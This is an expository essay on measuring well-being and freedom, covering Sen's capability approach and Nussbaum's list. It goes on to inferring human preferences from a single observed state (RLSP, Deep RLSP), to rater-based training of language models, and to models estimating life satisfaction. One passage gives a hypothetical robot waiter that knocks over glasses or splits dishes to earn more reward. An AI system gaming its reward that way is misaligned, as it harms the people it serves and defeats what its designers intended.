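Life expectancy is an outcome, but it is good evidence of freedom, because very few people who could live to 75 would choose to die at 50. Schooling is weaker evidence because children rarely choose how long they attend, although an adult who learned to read has more options than one who didn't. Income is only a means to freedom. The index also leaves out political freedom, so a country can score highly even if it imprisons its critics.

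Outcomes like these can still be more informative than national income. Sen compared China and India using World Bank figures, which showed China's gross national product per head growing by 5.0% a year since 1960 and India's by 1.3%. China's was only 19% higher in 1982, so these growth rates imply that India's was about 85% higher in 1960 (Sen writes 54%, but that is China's level as a percentage of India's). Other estimates for 1960 put the two countries at about the same level or China ahead. The evidence on people's lives was clearer. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. Sen added that China had done worse at preventing famine and giving people access to news.

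Outcomes can also reveal inequality within a family. A household's purchases don't show who eats the food. Sen therefore looked at death, illness and undernourishment in India, and found that females died at higher rates than males at most ages under 35 and that they used medical services less.

Surveys can reveal more about people's opportunities by asking why they go without something. Sen praises the British study *Poor Britain*, in which Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked the public which goods everyone needed and found considerable agreement. About a seventh of the population fell short of that standard. The survey also distinguished people who couldn't afford an item from those who didn't want it, much as Sen distinguishes starving from fasting. But people adapt to going without, so someone who gave up hope of a holiday years ago may say she doesn't want one. The question also misses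 obstacles other than money, such as a husband who forbids her to go.

Other surveys ask people directly what they can do. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists use to compare treatments, asks adults how independent they can be and how much love, friendship and enjoyment they can have. These questions are closer to Sen's idea, but the answers show only what people believe they can do. A woman who has never looked for a job may not know whether her family would stop her from taking one.

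A legal right doesn't show that someone is free to exercise it either. Nussbaum points out that many women have the right to vote but face violence if they leave the house. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes a capability as a combination of a person's internal formation and external possibility. To measure whether someone can speak freely, for instance, a researcher would have to find out whether she has had the education to form and express her views and whether anyone would punish her for doing so.

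Researchers can't observe the lives a person didn't lead, but they can sometimes infer that an option was missing by seeing what happens when it becomes available. Suppose 5 of the 100 women in a village work in the nearby town. A safe bus service starts, and soon 30 do. If nothing else has changed, about 25 women had probably lacked an option they wanted. The other 70 may prefer to stay in the village, or something else may still be stopping them.

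### Who decides which freedoms count

A researcher has to decide which capabilities matter before measuring them. Nussbaum has proposed ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with concern for animals and nature; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She holds that a society is not fully just unless it guarantees every citizen a threshold level of each.

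Nussbaum's main complaint about Sen is that he treats freedom as a general good without specifying which freedoms matter. Freedoms often conflict, as when a company's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some are trivial. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Nussbaum thinks voting is a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet is not, so willingness to pay is a poor measure of how important either is.

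Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, replies that different purposes require different lists. A list for studying extreme poverty may need only a few capabilities, while one for studying human rights needs others. He wants people to select and weigh the capabilities through public discussion, and he objects to any list that they could not revise as their understanding improved. Nussbaum describes her own list as open to revision, so this disagreement seems smaller than it first appears. They differ more over what to do when the public is wrong. Nussbaum argues that girls are entitled to an education even in a country that has decided otherwise.

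Her list also has limits as a measure of welfare. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum declines to offer a comprehensive assessment of quality of life, even for comparing societies, because citizens disagree about what makes a life good. If two countries met all ten thresholds, her theory wouldn't rank them.

Sen shows that lives can sometimes be compared without exact weights. Suppose a district's score for nourishment rises by 10 and its score for shelter falls by 4. If people agree that a point of shelter is worth between one and two points of nourishment, the district has gained the equivalent of 2 to 6 points of nourishment. If some people think a point of shelter is worth three, the district could instead have lost 2 points, and Sen would leave its situations before and after the change unranked.

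Researchers can also ask people what belongs on the list. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, David Clark draws on a survey of how ordinary South Africans see a good life. He concludes that capabilities are a better framework than happiness or resources alone, but that the three overlap more than Sen suggests. People who write their own list may therefore include some of the possessions and pleasures that Sen treats as secondary.

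### The charge of paternalism

If wishes can shrink to fit people's circumstances, someone has to decide which wishes to discount, and may impose her own. In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire* (2006), the British economist Robert Sugden contrasts Sen with John Stuart Mill. In his reading, Sen ties well-being to the freedom to choose what a person has reason to desire, which democratic discussion is expected to determine, whereas Mill ties it to the freedom to act on one's own desires, whatever they are, from a fair starting share of resources. Sugden sides with Mill because he sees no need for a collective judgement about what is valuable in life.

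Sen had already argued that overriding someone's desires is different from overriding her judgement. A smoker may want a cigarette and also think she would be better off without it. In Sen's view, paternalism becomes an issue only when others reject her own evaluation of her life. This distinction helps with the smoker, but not with a woman who has never been to school and sincerely believes girls don't need schooling. If her evaluation has adapted to her circumstances along with her desires, Sen has to either accept it or overrule it.

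Nussbaum avoids much of the problem by aiming for capabilities instead of functionings. A government can open evening classes for women without making anyone attend, and those who don't want to learn to read lose only their share of the cost. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) argues that her approach follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have, provided they don't harm others, and that Sugden's criticism succeeds only on a narrow reading of Sen. The reply is convincing for adults but less so for children, since somebody else has to decide whether they go to school.

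Opening the classes may also change what the women want. Nussbaum (2014) argues that capabilities encourage people to hope and prevent pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming. That is a reason to provide capabilities, but it makes attendance harder to interpret. If most of the women attend after a year, they may have wanted to learn all along or started wanting to once it became possible.

### Measuring the causes of well-being instead

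Dasgupta, whose work on shadow prices supports the case for measuring comprehensive wealth, would avoid many of these difficulties by measuring the determinants of well-being, such as food, shelter and schools, rather than its constituents (health, happiness and freedom). The method in *Inclusive National Accounts* (Dasgupta, 2012) is to add up the determinants, weighting each by its shadow price, so that nobody has to observe well-being itself.

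Determinants also provide evidence about the future. A survey of what people can do now would not show that their country is running down its soil and water, and Dasgupta considers the Human Development Index unsuitable for judging whether development is sustainable.

The weights are hard to find. Suppose an extra kilogram of grain adds 3 units of well-being for a healthy person and 1 for a person with parasites, and half the population has parasites. An economist who uses the average weight of 2 will value 100 kilograms at 200 units, but if all the grain goes to people with parasites, it adds only 100. To find the right weight, researchers have to measure how well nourished different people become, which is a constituent of well-being. Once they know the weights, though, counting sacks of grain may be cheaper than examining everyone who eats it.

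The method is harder to apply to freedom. Dasgupta includes institutions among a society's assets and points out that they affect the value of other assets. Corrupt courts, for example, make property worth less because owners can't defend it. Similarly, a law that lets women own land could, in principle, make land contribute more to well-being. But nobody buys or sells such a law, so to value it, an economist would have to find out what women could do with the land that they could not do before.

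## Inferring a reward function from a single observed state

So far the observer has usually been an economist who wants to advise a government. In AI research, the observer is often a machine that will act on what it infers. Engineers train many such machines by reinforcement learning. They write a reward function, and the machine tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It works less well for housework such as cleaning a table, because it is very hard to write a reward function that covers everything people care about.

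Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a method that economists developed separately to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Both methods can use the same formula for the probability that a person takes a given action, but they interpret it differently. If a commuter takes the slower road one day in ten, the economists assume that she had a reason they couldn't see, such as an errand. The AI researchers treat the randomness as part of how she decides. She lost nothing by taking the slower road if the economists' interpretation is right, but she may have wasted her time if the AI researchers' is.

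The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance and hills, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

An observer can't identify a single reward function even from that many trips. Any behaviour can be explained by giving each action a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a commuter turns left at the bank 90% of the time and otherwise goes straight on, turning left gets −0.1 and going straight on gets −2.3. These rewards fit her behaviour, but they imply that she likes the turn itself, when she may turn left only because her office is that way. The two explanations would predict different routes if the road layout changed. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what kinds of mistakes she makes,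 so it adds to the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The observer can largely resolve the ambiguity by watching her in two places where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences.

### The unbroken vase

Shah and colleagues asked what a robot could infer if it arrived too late to observe anyone. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward function counts only being at the door, the robot will knock the vase over. It may predict that the vase will break, but its reward function doesn't penalize breaking it.

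Engineers can't easily prevent such side effects by listing them, because people rarely think to mention things that are already the way they like them. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot waiter that earns a reward for every dish it serves. It might knock over glasses while rushing, or split one dish into several to earn more.

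One remedy is to penalise the robot for changing anything, but this also discourages changes that people want. A robot fetching coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would use water and affect the coffee machine.

Shah and colleagues instead try to infer which changes people mind. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now while crossing the room. The intact vase suggests that she has been walking round it. The same reasoning explains why doing nothing is often a good default for a robot. People have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so most changes would make it worse.

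The room gives no evidence of whether Alice likes walking on the carpet, because it would look the same either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes a different carpet that would show footprints. If that carpet is pristine even though it lies on a route to somewhere people go, they have probably been avoiding it.

### Adding up the possible pasts

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The program assumes that Alice has been acting for *T* steps, and that her reward in any state *s* is a weighted sum of features:

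*r*(*s*) = θ₁*f*₁(*s*) + θ₂*f*₂(*s*) + …

One feature might be the number of broken vases, and another might be whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The researchers choose the features, and the program has to find the weights θ.

It also needs a model of how Alice acts. RLSP assumes that she is roughly rational, and that in state *s* she takes action *a* with probability

P(*a* | *s*) = e^*Q*(*s*, *a*) ÷ (the sum of e^*Q*(*s*, *b*) over every action *b* open to her).

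*Q*(*s*, *a*) is roughly the total reward she can expect by the end of the *T* steps if she takes action *a* now. She often makes small mistakes but rarely makes large ones. If she has two options of equal value, she takes each half the time. If one is better by 1 unit, she takes it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3 units, 95% of the time.

The probability of a whole history is

P(first state) × P(*a* | *s*) × P(next state | *s*, *a*) × … , with the last two factors repeated for every step.

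The factor for the next state comes from the dynamics, which the program must be given in advance. For a given set of weights, the program adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the room as the robot found it. It then adjusts the weights to increase that total, and repeats this until no small adjustment increases it further.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times. Each time she could take a shortcut that is worth 1 unit to her but would break the vase. For simplicity, we treat each trip as a separate choice. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the long way round with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and the vase survives all five trips with probability 0.27⁵ ≈ 0.0014. If breaking it would lower her reward by 4 units, the shortcut is 3 units worse than the long way. She then takes the long way with probability 0.95 on each trip, and the vase survives all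 five with probability 0.78. The intact vase is therefore about 560 times as likely if she minds breaking it this much as if she doesn't care.

To find the weights, the program compares what happened in each possible past with what its current weights predict Alice would do. If the initial weights treat her as indifferent to the vase breaking, they predict that she took the shortcut 5 × 0.73 ≈ 3.7 times. In the only past that leaves the vase intact, she never took it, so the program raises its estimate of how much she dislikes a broken vase. Once the estimate reaches 4 units, the predicted number of shortcuts is only about 0.24, so further adjustments are small.

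The intact vase is much weaker evidence of how strongly Alice minds breaking it. If the penalty for breaking it is 10 units, the vase survives with probability 0.999, only about 1.3 times the probability for a penalty of 4. A higher penalty always fits slightly better, so a program that maximized only fit would keep raising its estimate without limit. Shah and colleagues prevent this by giving each weight a normal prior distribution centered on zero. In our example, the best estimate of the penalty is about 1.7 units if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and about 3.5 if it has a standard deviation of 3. An observer can be confident that Alice minds, but the estimate of how much she minds depends heavily on the prior.

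An intact vase in a corner that Alice never passes is no evidence of whether she cares about it, because it survives with probability 1 either way. If she could have broken it only by making a detour that lowers her reward by 3 units, its survival is very weak evidence that she cares. It survives five trips with probability 0.78 if she is indifferent and 0.995 if breaking it would lower her reward by another 4 units, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 to 1.

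### Tests in small grids

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simulated rooms made of a few squares. In all but one of the tests, the robot got an incomplete reward function. RLSP always added the reward it had inferred from the room. The researchers compared this method with a robot that used only the reward function it was given and with two kinds of penalty. One penalty was for any difference from the original room's features. The other, relative reachability, was for making other states harder to reach, as breaking a vase does.

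| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the robot's path | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instructions include this | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
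| Train needs a battery, but the instructions omit this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train example shows why the program needs a model of the dynamics. The train moves around its track by itself, so its position is always changing. A robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to keep it in one place. The dynamics explain the train's position without any assumption that Alice cared about it, so RLSP put no weight on that position.

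In the apple test, Alice started with an empty basket and ended with two apples in it. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, so the robot continued picking them. But some of the inferred weights were wrong. When Alice used one of two batteries to keep the train running, RLSP inferred both that she wanted a running train and that she disliked having batteries. From a single state, it is almost impossible to tell whether she used the battery to run the train or because she disliked having batteries.

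RLSP failed with the distant vase because no sensible route from Alice's starting point went near it. The program gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to the door. When the researchers didn't tell the program where Alice had started, it considered every starting point. Her shortest path from some of them would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase was evidence that she cared about keeping it intact, and the robot avoided it.

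The robot was right to avoid the vase, but it did so only because the program's calculation included pasts that never happened. RLSP treats a lack of evidence as indifference. A weight near zero can mean that Alice doesn't care, or that the room contains no information about whether she cares. In the second case, the robot should ask her, or at least be careful. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could question Alice when the inferred reward conflicts with her instructions, but no such conflict arises here.

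The program also has to assume a value for *T*, the number of steps for which Alice has been acting. If *T* is too small, her few actions could have served many different goals, and the program learns little. If *T* is too large, the program still infers what the robot shouldn't break, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence, but it becomes worse at inferring tasks. Suppose Alice either picks an apple or rests at each step, and the basket holds two apples. If she had three steps, picking seems to be worth about 0.7 units more to her than resting. If the program wrongly assumes she had 100 steps, picking seems to be worth about 3.9 units less to her than resting.

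Shah and colleagues found that with a badly wrong *T*, the robot did about as well as if it had followed its instructions alone, which they describe as graceful. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP "highly sensitive" to *T*. Both descriptions are fair, because a wrong *T* did little damage in these tests only thanks to the robot's instructions, which an observer trying to learn what Alice values doesn't have.

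### Simulating backwards

A program can go through every possible past in a small grid, but not for a robot with many joints that can each be at any angle. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, therefore sample likely pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action came just before a given state, and another to predict which earlier state that action started from. It alternates between the two to step backwards through time.

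From the start of each such path, the program simulates forwards what somebody with the currently estimated reward function would do. It raises the reward for features more common in the backward simulations and lowers it for features more common in the forward ones. For example, if the current estimate implies that the user wants to break a vase that is actually intact, the forward simulations will contain a broken vase and the backward ones won't, so the program lowers the reward for a broken vase. It stops adjusting when the two sets of simulations match.

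Another network learns the features, usually from recordings of random movements, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It summarises any state of the robot in 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Lindner and colleagues didn't let the program learn its features from the observed state because one state contains too little information. The program would probably have learned a useless reward function that gives 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state.

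The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots, including a two-legged "cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a pole that must be kept balanced. They first trained a program on the true reward function for each task, then gave Deep RLSP only a few states from that program's behaviour. They compared it with a much simpler method that rewards the robot for being in states similar to those few. Each score for both methods is an average of three runs.

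| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Similarity, 1 state | Similarity, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | 12,829 |
| Hopper moves forwards | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 3,103 |
| Pole stays upright | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 3 |

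From one state, Deep RLSP got between 30% and 55% of the score of a program that knew the true reward, which is impressive given how little information it had. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) notes that an earlier method needed people to compare 750 pairs of video clips to teach the cheetah to run forwards. But the hopper's score depends on how the test treats falls. The table uses a version that subtracts points for a fall, while the standard version stops when the hopper falls. In the standard version, Deep RLSP scored only 68 out of a possible 3,274 or so from one state.

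The similarity method did better than Deep RLSP at running backwards and about as well at running forwards, so simulating the past seems to have added little to those tasks. Each state includes the speeds and positions of the robot's joints, so one snapshot of a running cheetah shows how it is moving. Simulating the past helped more with the pole, although the large spread between runs suggests that only one run in three came close to success. It also helped with a trick in which the cheetah balances on its front leg, which Deep RLSP learned to imitate fairly well from a single state, while the similarity method learned nothing like it. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because their attempt to measure the resemblance gave no clear result.

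Deep RLSP looked back at most ten steps. When the researchers tried up to 30, the results got worse because small errors in the backward simulation accumulate. The reward functions it learned for tricks such as jumping and balancing also led to worse behaviour when the researchers trained a cheetah robot harder on them, with the robot jumping erratically or falling over. A reward function can therefore be good enough to reproduce roughly what someone did and still be a poor guide to what would be best for them.

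The tests were also favourable to the method because every state came from a single program that was good at maximising a fixed reward. The method assumes that somebody has optimised the state, which was true by design in these tests but is not guaranteed in real homes.

### Dust, moving boxes and air

Rohin Shah has listed several ways in which the real world departs from RLSP's assumptions, and economists have met versions of most of them.

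If a program can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it will infer that Alice wants her vases dusty. An economist would make a similar mistake by treating the number of houses in Detroit as evidence of how many people want to live there now, without allowing for how slowly houses disappear. Both observers see the current state correctly but misunderstand how it changes when nobody intervenes. They can correct this by learning how dust settles and houses decay, which doesn't require knowing anyone's values.

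RLSP also assumes that Alice had finished what she was doing when the robot arrived. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes having a living room full of cardboard boxes. Similarly, house prices on a noisy street can mislead economists when buyers expect a new bypass to make it quieter. In both cases, the observer has to consider what people were preparing for.

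RLSP assumes that one person shaped the observed state, but a home or city is usually the work of many people with different values. Suppose two flatmates disagree about the heating, and the thermostat is set to 18 degrees because the one who pays the bill controls it. A program that attributes the setting to a single user will infer the bill payer's preference and apply it to both flatmates. Similarly, the large gardens in a town with strict zoning reflect the wishes of the residents who vote on the rules. Lindner and colleagues expect that cases with several people will need new algorithms, because other people's actions limit what each person can do.

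People's values also change, but RLSP treats them as fixed for all *T* steps. A piano in the living room may show only that its owner wanted to learn ten years ago. A larger *T* takes in more evidence, but more of it may be out of date. Economists face the same problem with buildings that have outlasted the people who wanted them, and with people who have stopped wanting what they can't get. If a family has lived without a garden for so long that it no longer wants one, its bare yard may match its current wishes but be a poor guide to what would be good for the family.

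The air is a harder case. People need oxygen, but the atmosphere contained it long before there were any people, and would contain about as much today whatever they valued. The observed state is therefore equally probable under every reward function, so RLSP gives oxygen a weight near zero, as it did with the distant vase. It might do even worse with carbon dioxide. People have added a great deal of it to the air, and if RLSP didn't recognise this as a side effect of burning fuel, it might infer that they wanted more.

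National accounts similarly give no value to fish in the sea, which nobody made or buys there. Economists can still estimate a shadow price for the fish, but only with other evidence of what is good for people. A program that has only the current state of the world lacks that evidence. Shah and colleagues think the problem matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems.

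### Leaving things alone

Shah thinks the state of the world is especially good evidence of what a robot should not do. He doesn't propose that a machine should take the inferred reward function as its whole goal. People can usually say what task they want done, but they forget to mention the hundreds of things they want left alone, and a robot can infer many of these from a room full of intact objects. The experiments support him, since RLSP still inferred what not to break when *T* was too large, even though it no longer inferred that the apples mattered.

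More generally, RLSP chooses a reward function that explains why Alice ended up in the current state, so that function will usually rate the state very highly. Without a better account of her mistakes and constraints, there is little basis for inferring that any other state would suit her more. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so its condition doesn't show how clean he would like it to be.

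If Bob asks the robot to tidy up, his instructions will conflict with the reward it has inferred. Shah and colleagues simply add the two together:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × reward in the instructions,

where the researchers choose λ. Suppose the inferred reward is 2 units for leaving a sock on the floor, and the instructions give 3 units for picking it up. The robot will pick it up only if λ is more than two thirds. The room itself contains no information about the right value of λ. In the experiments, the researchers could tune it because they knew the true reward, which nobody knows in a real home.

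Shah and colleagues suggest separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she wanted to preserve, so that a robot could ignore the task and keep only the conditions. One way to find those conditions would be to look at many people with different tasks. If ten people have crossed a room on different errands and none has broken the vase, they probably all want it intact. Shah and colleagues have not tested this proposal.

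Leaving things alone is a sensible default for a robot that fetches coffee, because if it wrongly leaves a sock on the floor, someone can pick it up. The same default would be much worse for a machine that plans a city, because many of a city's features persist even though few residents would choose them again. The machine would treat high fences, outdated streets and perhaps even segregation as things people had taken care to preserve.

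### Later work

Few researchers have continued this line of work, and Deep RLSP seems to have had no direct successor by late 2026. Most research on inferring rewards still uses records of what people did, probably because they contain far more information than a single state. Shah expected that inferring rewards from large recordings of people's behaviour would work better than RLSP, which can fail badly when the dynamics or features are slightly wrong.

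The closest later work is by Chandra and colleagues, who studied how people guess what somebody is trying to do from a single picture. Their program considers paths of every length that pass through the place where the person appears, without assuming that she has finished or has been acting for a fixed time. It assumes that the picture was equally likely to have been taken at any point on her path. The chance of seeing her at a particular point is therefore 1 in 4 on a path of 4 steps and 1 in 20 on a path of 20 steps.

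Like Deep RLSP, the program works backwards from what it observes. Chandra and colleagues borrowed the technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp to avoid computing rays that never reach the camera. Their program needed only 10 samples for each possible goal, while an earlier method had used more than 300,000. In one test, which poses the same kind of problem as the moving boxes, somebody is spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm goes off, and the observer has to guess the word from the unfinished stacks. Across the tests, the program's answers agreed closely with those of 200 people, but this does not show that the people guessed correctly. The program also chose from a short list of possible goals, and nobody has such a list for a person's values.

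Research on household robots has taken a more direct approach. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange objects in simulated pantries, fridges, cabinets and shelves, then tested whether programs could place additional objects where the same person had placed them. The programs looked for patterns in what each person kept together instead of simulating the past, and several used a language model's general knowledge of household objects.

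The best program received five of the person's earlier arrangements as well as the current one and placed 59% of objects correctly. A program that received only the current arrangement placed 37% correctly. The programs also differed in other ways, so the extra arrangements may not explain the whole gap, but we would expect a gap if a single state leaves a lot undetermined. Some of the human judges also complained that they couldn't tell what the person wanted. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) continues this research by studying the preferences behind people's arrangements.

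Tidying robots still need a model of people's mistakes. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that misplaced objects easily misled their best program. If someone absent-mindedly leaves a coffee mug in the fridge, the program may infer that they like to keep it there.

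## Learning values from large bodies of text

Some tidying programs use a language model, a program that predicts text, because people have written a great deal about where mugs and cheese belong. The corpus, the large body of text used to train a language model, also includes novels, laws, prayers and complaints, so it contains evidence about far more of what people value than any room does. The atmosphere would look the same whether or not people cared about oxygen, but what they have written about drowning is evidence that they do.

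A corpus is still an accumulated outcome that depends on who wrote, what survived and what somebody chose to copy. Suppose a town has 500 rich and 500 poor residents, and 200 of the rich and 50 of the poor keep diaries. A century later, a library scans all the surviving diaries, 100 by rich residents and 10 by poor residents. Poor people made up half the town but wrote 9% of these diaries. A historian who knows these numbers can give each poor resident's diary ten times as much weight as a rich resident's, but ten people who could write, and whose papers survived, are probably not typical of the 500.

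Developers of language models then choose which websites to copy, and they filter out text they consider bad. Most of the remaining text comes from rich countries with good internet access, and much of it is in English.

### From predicting words to rating answers

To train a language model, developers repeatedly have it predict the next word of a passage, then adjust it to give the actual word a higher probability. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that begin "He lied to his friend, and afterwards he felt". The next word is "guilty" in 900 of them and "fine" in 100. If the model gives "guilty" a probability of *q* and "fine" the remaining 1 − *q*, its average error by the usual measure is

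−0.9 × ln(*q*) − 0.1 × ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* is 0.9.

The model now has information about what people think of lying, although nothing in its training marked guilt as the better response. In the same way, it learns how a con man boasts. It also learns how often people write about things, which can differ greatly from how much those things matter to them. For example, newspapers report far more on plane crashes than on diabetes.

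Developers usually go on to train the model on people's choices. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this training usually assumes that people choose roughly in line with a reward function, following the same kind of formula that RLSP uses for Alice's actions. If raters pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, that formula puts A's reward ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. Developers fit a reward function to many such comparisons, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well.

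The 60% could mean that every rater slightly prefers A, or that 60 raters in 100 always prefer A and the other 40 always prefer B. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases. If the model learns to give answer A every time, nobody loses much in the first case, but in the second it gives 40 people in 100 the answer they like less.

A shopper's choices are informative partly because she pays for what she picks and has to live with it. A rater who compares two pieces of advice about a divorce won't have to follow either, so she may simply prefer the one that sounds kinder.

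It is often unclear who the raters are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Only 29 gave the number of raters, though some used no human raters. The researchers who trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on comparisons acknowledged fitting it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

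### Measuring happiness from books

Researchers were using text to estimate well-being before language models became common. Consistent surveys of life satisfaction go back only to the 1970s, so Hills, Proto and Sgroi built an index from the words in old books (*Historical Analysis of National Subjective Wellbeing Using Millions of Digitized Books*, 2015). Their extended 2019 version covers Britain, the United States, Germany and Italy from 1820 to 2009.

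The method relies on volunteers who rated how good or bad individual words made them feel, on a scale from 1 to 9. The index for a year is the average rating of the words printed that year, with each word weighted by how often it appears. Suppose the only rated words are "love" (8), "table" (5) and "war" (2). If they make up 30%, 50% and 20% of the rated words in a peaceful year, the index is

0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.3.

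If "love" and "war" swap shares the next year, the index falls to 4.7.

The word counts came from Google Books, which has more than 8 million volumes, about 6% of all books ever printed. To check the index, the researchers compared it with surveys of life satisfaction in Britain, Germany and Italy between 1973 and 2009. After they subtracted each country's average, the correlation was 0.53. The correlation between life satisfaction and GDP was 0.36. The index also fell during the world wars and the American Civil War, as one would expect.

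The known biases of book collections matter more over long periods. Publishers decide what gets printed, and one British publisher accepted only 3 of 5,000 unsolicited novels. Hills and his co-authors argue that this selection helps, because publishers look for books that suit the public's mood. But in 1820 the book-buying public was mostly well off, and it later became much broader. Literary fashions changed too, so a gloomier index may mean that novelists had turned to realism. Censorship probably makes Nazi Germany look happier than it was. Such collections also give a book that nobody read the same weight as a bestseller.

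Hills and colleagues corrected for changes in literature by assuming either that it changed in the same way in all four countries or that each country had its own steady trend. Neither correction would remove the effect of a temporary fashion for gloomy writing in Britain alone. The researchers advised caution about long-term comparisons. The index is reasonable evidence that a war made people unhappier, but it can't reliably show whether the British were happier in 1850 than in 1950.

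The implied trade-offs are uncertain even in the short run. In the 2015 version, a year of internal conflict lowered well-being as much as a 50% fall in GDP would. In the 2019 version, the equivalent fall was about 30%.

### Estimating life satisfaction with language models

A language model can estimate the well-being of a particular person instead of a whole country. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people about their lives and opinions. They gave four models details about each of 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as age, income, health and how free the person felt. The models then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

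The language models' estimates were wrong by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, depending on the model, compared with 1.37 points for an ordinary statistical regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's actual answers about life satisfaction, which the language models didn't get. But the models' errors were also systematic. They gave too little weight to income and to feeling free, and three of the four gave too much weight to education. A likely reason is that people write about education as a mark of success, even though it adds little to satisfaction once income and other factors are taken into account.

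The models also made countries look too similar. Among people in similar circumstances, average satisfaction ranged across countries from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of that level. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico and Colombia. They were also generally less accurate for poorer countries with less internet access, which probably supply less of the training text.

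To test how models handle unfamiliar information, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave them invented studies in which people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. They then asked the models about people with habits in between, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends. In three of the four models, estimated satisfaction changed gradually with the similarity of the wording. The researchers concluded that models rely on surface similarity instead of understanding. That conclusion seems too strong for this test, since a person who knew nothing else about fairies might also reason from the closest case. In the published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) advise against using such estimates in place of people's own reports.

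Newer models show some of the same problems. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six models on 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Within an income group, people's answers typically had a standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' estimates varied much less, with standard deviations from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

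Some of this is the same shift towards the average seen in wealth maps made from satellite images, and regressions also narrowed the spread. Even so, a ministry that used the estimates to count very unhappy people could get the number badly wrong.

The models were better at showing where satisfaction varies most. Poorer people's answers vary more than richer people's, and all six models reproduced this pattern once Powdthavee adjusted for the narrower spread of the models' estimates. For Claude Sonnet 5, the pattern hardly changed when he removed income from the descriptions, which still included each person's job and answers about hardship and control over their life. The estimates therefore depend on respondents' survey answers as well as on what the model learned from its corpus.

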